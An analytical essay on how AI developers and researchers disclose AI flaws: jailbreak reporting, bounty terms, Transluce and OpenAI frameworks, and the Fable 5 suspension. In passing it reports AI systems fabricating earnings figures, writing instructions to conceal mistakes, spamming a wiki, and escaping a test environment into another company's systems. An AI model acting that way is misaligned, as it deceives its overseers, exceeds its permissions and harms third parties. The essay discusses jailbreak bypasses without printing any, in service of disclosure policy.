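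Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were applying conclusions about software disclosure without checking that the reasons behind them still held. Like Swire, they compared how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain most from a finding they can use but could not have made themselves, and little from one they would soon have made anyway or lack the skill to use. Defenders gain little if no solution exists, or if it costs too much to put in place everywhere.

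Software does well on these tests, and locks do worse. Other people often find the same software flaw, a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

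Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often closer to the master key, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used an AI system to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can correct. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to monitor the calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

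That conclusion applies mainly to research that gives people a new ability, such as the code for a text generator. It applies less well to the discovery that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because the fault is in the product. Shevlane and Dafoe say in an appendix that a key solution in such cases is to fix the technology itself. They also considered only the security benefits of openness, which left out others such as the chance to hold laboratories to account. And they were slightly too optimistic about software, since some fixes reach users slowly, as Linux fixes do on Android phones.

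### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

Adding a missing length check fixes the invoice program, and once a customer has the fix, the overlong title never works again. A jailbreak usually can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Developers often respond with a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker, but it thinks making any model completely resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

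Unlike a length check, the new, stricter classifier also inconveniences honest customers every day, because it blocks more harmless requests for help with programming.

Google has given the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to run a disclosure program for them, saying that such issues need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both look for jailbreaks themselves, quote this explanation in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

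An attack on one model may also work on others. 0DIN (2026), Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws, lists a jailbreak that affected 13 models from seven developers. The finder reported it in July 2025, and 0DIN published the record about seven months later. The affected models include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the attack evidently worked on a model released after the finder's report. By contrast, the flaw in the invoice company's software would affect its rivals only if they had used the same library.

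Three of the 13 are versions of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Meta can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have. The invoice company's customers want the patch because it protects them from theft, but someone who downloaded a model to write malware does not want a safer version and can keep using the old one indefinitely. Volkswagen could not easily repair its car keys either, but the cars' owners wanted them fixed. By contrast, a developer can change a model that runs on its own servers for every user at once, including criminals.

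Some test results would be dangerous even if the developer fixed the model perfectly. An exploit for the invoice program becomes less useful as customers update, but if a tester gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, the explanation is just as useful to a murderer after the chatbot stops giving it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly point out that plans for a uranium centrifuge do not help anyone build a better bunker.

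### Developers as judges of their own work

These differences don't make a developer's account of its own product more trustworthy. Schneier's complaint that software companies bear little of the cost of their flaws applies to many AI flaws too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. Developers like to advertise how well a model has withstood outside testing, and a serious finding undermines that claim. Acknowledging a flaw in writing might also help someone who later sues the developer for negligence.

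In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, along with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave has better contacts because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several large developers before release. In his experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and do not promise to act. Both men would benefit from more outside testing, but their experience is much like what Anderson and Schneier described in software twenty years earlier.

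Secrecy also fails if other people find the same attack. In research by one of the two, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. If one team can build an attack from public techniques, another will probably find it too. Unlike RAND's rediscovery rate, though, this result doesn't measure how often two teams find the same jailbreak. The large number of jailbreaks could even support Rescorla's argument, because reporting one of hundreds protects hardly anybody unless the developer uses it to block many others.

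Customers and regulators also need to know how often a product fails. A hospital choosing between two chatbots cannot compare them if each company keeps its error rates private. OpenAI has accepted the general point, saying that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*).

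OpenAI published that statement on 16 September 2026, less than two weeks after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept quiet. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents were involved and that it had not told the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The EU code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but it is unclear whether the wiki incident counts as either.

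### Five kinds of finding

Both cases are right about some findings. Someone may cite safety to withhold either a weapon recipe or an error rate, but withholding the recipe protects the public from a weapon, while withholding the error rate keeps people from learning how often a system fails.

| Finding | Who can fix it, and how fast | What an attacker gains from the details | What the public loses by silence |
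|---|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak prompt | The developer of a hosted model, sometimes within weeks, but rarely completely | A tool that needs little skill | Little, if people still learn that the safeguards failed |
| An attack that works across developers | Each developer separately; nobody can fix copies already downloaded | Many targets for the price of one | Protection for users of every model whose developer has not heard |
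| Details of a dangerous capability | The developer can block the answers, but nobody can make published details safe again | Possibly a step towards mass harm | Almost nothing from missing details, but a lot if the capability itself stays secret |
| Measured rates of deception or other misbehavior | The developer, by retraining, on no predictable schedule | Very little | The means to compare products and decide where to trust them |
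| Weaknesses in a developer's safeguards | The developer, quickly for a simple gap and slowly for a fault in the design | Anything from nothing to a way in, depending on the detail | The means to check the developer's promises |

A jailbreak prompt is the finding most like a software exploit, and the usual disclosure rules fit it fairly well. The non-profit evaluator Transluce adopted such rules in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats the most serious safeguard failures as security vulnerabilities if they would give attackers meaningful help and the developer has a feasible fix. Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days.

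Transluce may withhold some of its prompts even after a fix. This would make little sense for the invoice program, where anyone can check the patch with the published title. But a developer could train a model to refuse twenty published prompts without correcting the underlying weakness, and someone with another twenty unpublished prompts can test for that.

When an attack works on several developers' systems, who gets the report matters more than the disclosure deadline. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about each company's own products. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know the developers' forms existed, and even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

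The team's tool, also called FLARE-AI, sends a single report to several developers and coordinators. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the tool was released in July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can already exchange information privately through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use this channel. Developers outside the forum may not learn of a flaw, and some bounty agreements leave it unclear whether the person who found it may tell them.

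Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is strongest for details of dangerous capabilities. A disclosure deadline doesn't suit these details, because a recipe for a nerve agent never becomes safe to publish. Transluce makes an exception to its publication rule for such material, and takes particular care with downloadable models that nobody can patch. The public doesn't need the recipe, but it does need to know that a model on sale would supply one in order to judge the risk or ask for better safeguards.

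Developers' agreements often keep both secret. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not disclose "even resolved" ones without the company's consent. A second Anthropic program, for jailbreaks that help with hacking, covers one of its models. It requires no confidentiality agreement and lets finders publish once they have coordinated the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the second program after a public dispute with the US government.

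Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests a more defensible reason for secrecy. A vendor can patch a flaw that an AI model has found in its software, but if a model explains how to make a poison, no patch can protect people from it. This justifies keeping the prompt and the answer secret permanently, but not the fact that the safeguards failed.

When a finding is a misbehavior rate, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to publish sooner. Suppose a model invents figures in 3% of the financial reports it writes, and its developer does not know how to stop it. Publishing that rate would let accountants start checking the figures immediately and would give criminals very little they could use. Transluce therefore decides case by case whether to warn developers about behavioral flaws before publishing. It considers whether a fix is likely in the meantime and whether publicity would help customers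 choose a safer product.

OpenAI's September framework also allows less time before publication than most software disclosure policies. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish cases within six business days if they need no further investigation, and within twelve if they need a minor one. Complicated cases, generally those involving other organisations, can take longer. OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model made up earnings figures that it had been asked for but could not find. In another, a model in training wrote itself instructions to conceal mistakes.

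The reports gave outsiders evidence they would not otherwise have had, and an attacker has no obvious way to profit from the invented earnings. But the earliest incident dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behavior observed in the previous six months, so the company may have noticed some of it late. A six-day target does not help until somebody notices the problem. OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident, although employees can appeal to senior management if they object to keeping one private.

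A list of incidents also doesn't show how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI found 27 cases in which a model had added unauthorized instructions to its own working summaries, which could be alarming or trivial depending on how many summaries the model wrote. Developers reasonably object that if they publish such counts, a company that searches carefully will report more misbehavior than one that barely looks, and its product will seem worse. Common tests would reduce this problem. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared disclosure standards and that he hoped the company's reports would help create some.

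Weaknesses in safeguards are harder to classify, because the phrase covers both a general fault and directions for exploiting it. Kerckhoffs's distinction between the system and the key helps separate the two. In July 2026 Anthropic published a long list of which hacking-related requests the classifiers on its model Fable 5 should block and which they should allow. Criminals can read the list, but so can security professionals who want to know why the model refused them. A specific request that gets past the classifiers is more like a copied key, and the company has good reason to keep it private until it stops working.

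Some safeguard failures affect people who never chose to use the product. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the models accessed a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face needed the technical details at once to protect itself. The public needed to know that the controls had failed, and OpenAI could explain that without describing how to repeat the break-in. Chen attributed the incidents partly to insufficient security controls and partly to models improving faster than OpenAI had expected. If OpenAI had stayed silent, outsiders would have had no reason to question those controls.

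### From report to publication: Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the company disagreed with the government's decision and described the finding as at most a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

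Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It gave the same tasks to other models, including weaker ones, and several found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only enabled routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier to stop the technique, and government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

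Anthropic's public account gives most of what a customer would want to know without giving an attacker the method.

| Part of the finding | What Anthropic made public |
|---|---|
| The fact | Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| Severity | Minor, in the company's opinion, because weaker models could do the same work |
| Affected model | Fable 5, with the names of other models that produced the same results |
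| Fix | A new classifier, announced on 30 June, that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| The prompt | Withheld |

An attacker learns from this that a bypass existed and that it now almost always fails. Customers learn why they lost the model for nearly three weeks, and programmers learn why it refuses more of their requests. A longer embargo would have protected nobody, because the government's order had already made the problem public.

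The severity of the finding is disputed and hard to check. The government thought it serious enough to restrict the model, while the company that wanted to sell the model thought it minor. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, but readers cannot repeat it without the prompt. With software, the finder could publish the exploit after a patch so that everyone could check it, but this prompt might still work on another developer's model.

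An independent body could examine the prompt in confidence and publish only its rating. Government researchers did some of this for Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that they found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent organisation to grade reports for all developers, notify those affected and publish how long each developer takes to fix its flaws. The organisation would have to keep the reports secret, because a collection of working jailbreaks would attract the same thieves as the EU's collection of unfixed software flaws.

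Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline worldwide would probably have been rated CJS-0.

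That result is defensible, because there is little point in blocking one model from doing what several others will do on request. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious then if it led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would score zero now that every scanner detects Log4Shell. The draft also lets graders raise a rating but never lower it below the calculated score, which limits a developer's freedom to play down a finding. Graders can raise a rating if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, so the scale partly addresses Shevlane and Dafoe's main concern.

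The rule for scoring how easily attackers could obtain a jailbreak is more questionable. A public technique gets the full score, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can get zero. Publication does make a jailbreak easier to obtain, but other people may already have a technique that its finder has kept confidential. Software vendors in 2001 also assumed that nobody else knew about a flaw if its finder kept quiet. Anthropic can check that assumption better than they could, because it runs Fable 5 on its own servers and already analyses past use for signs of abuse. It could search for earlier uses of a reported technique and publish the result along with the date of the fix.
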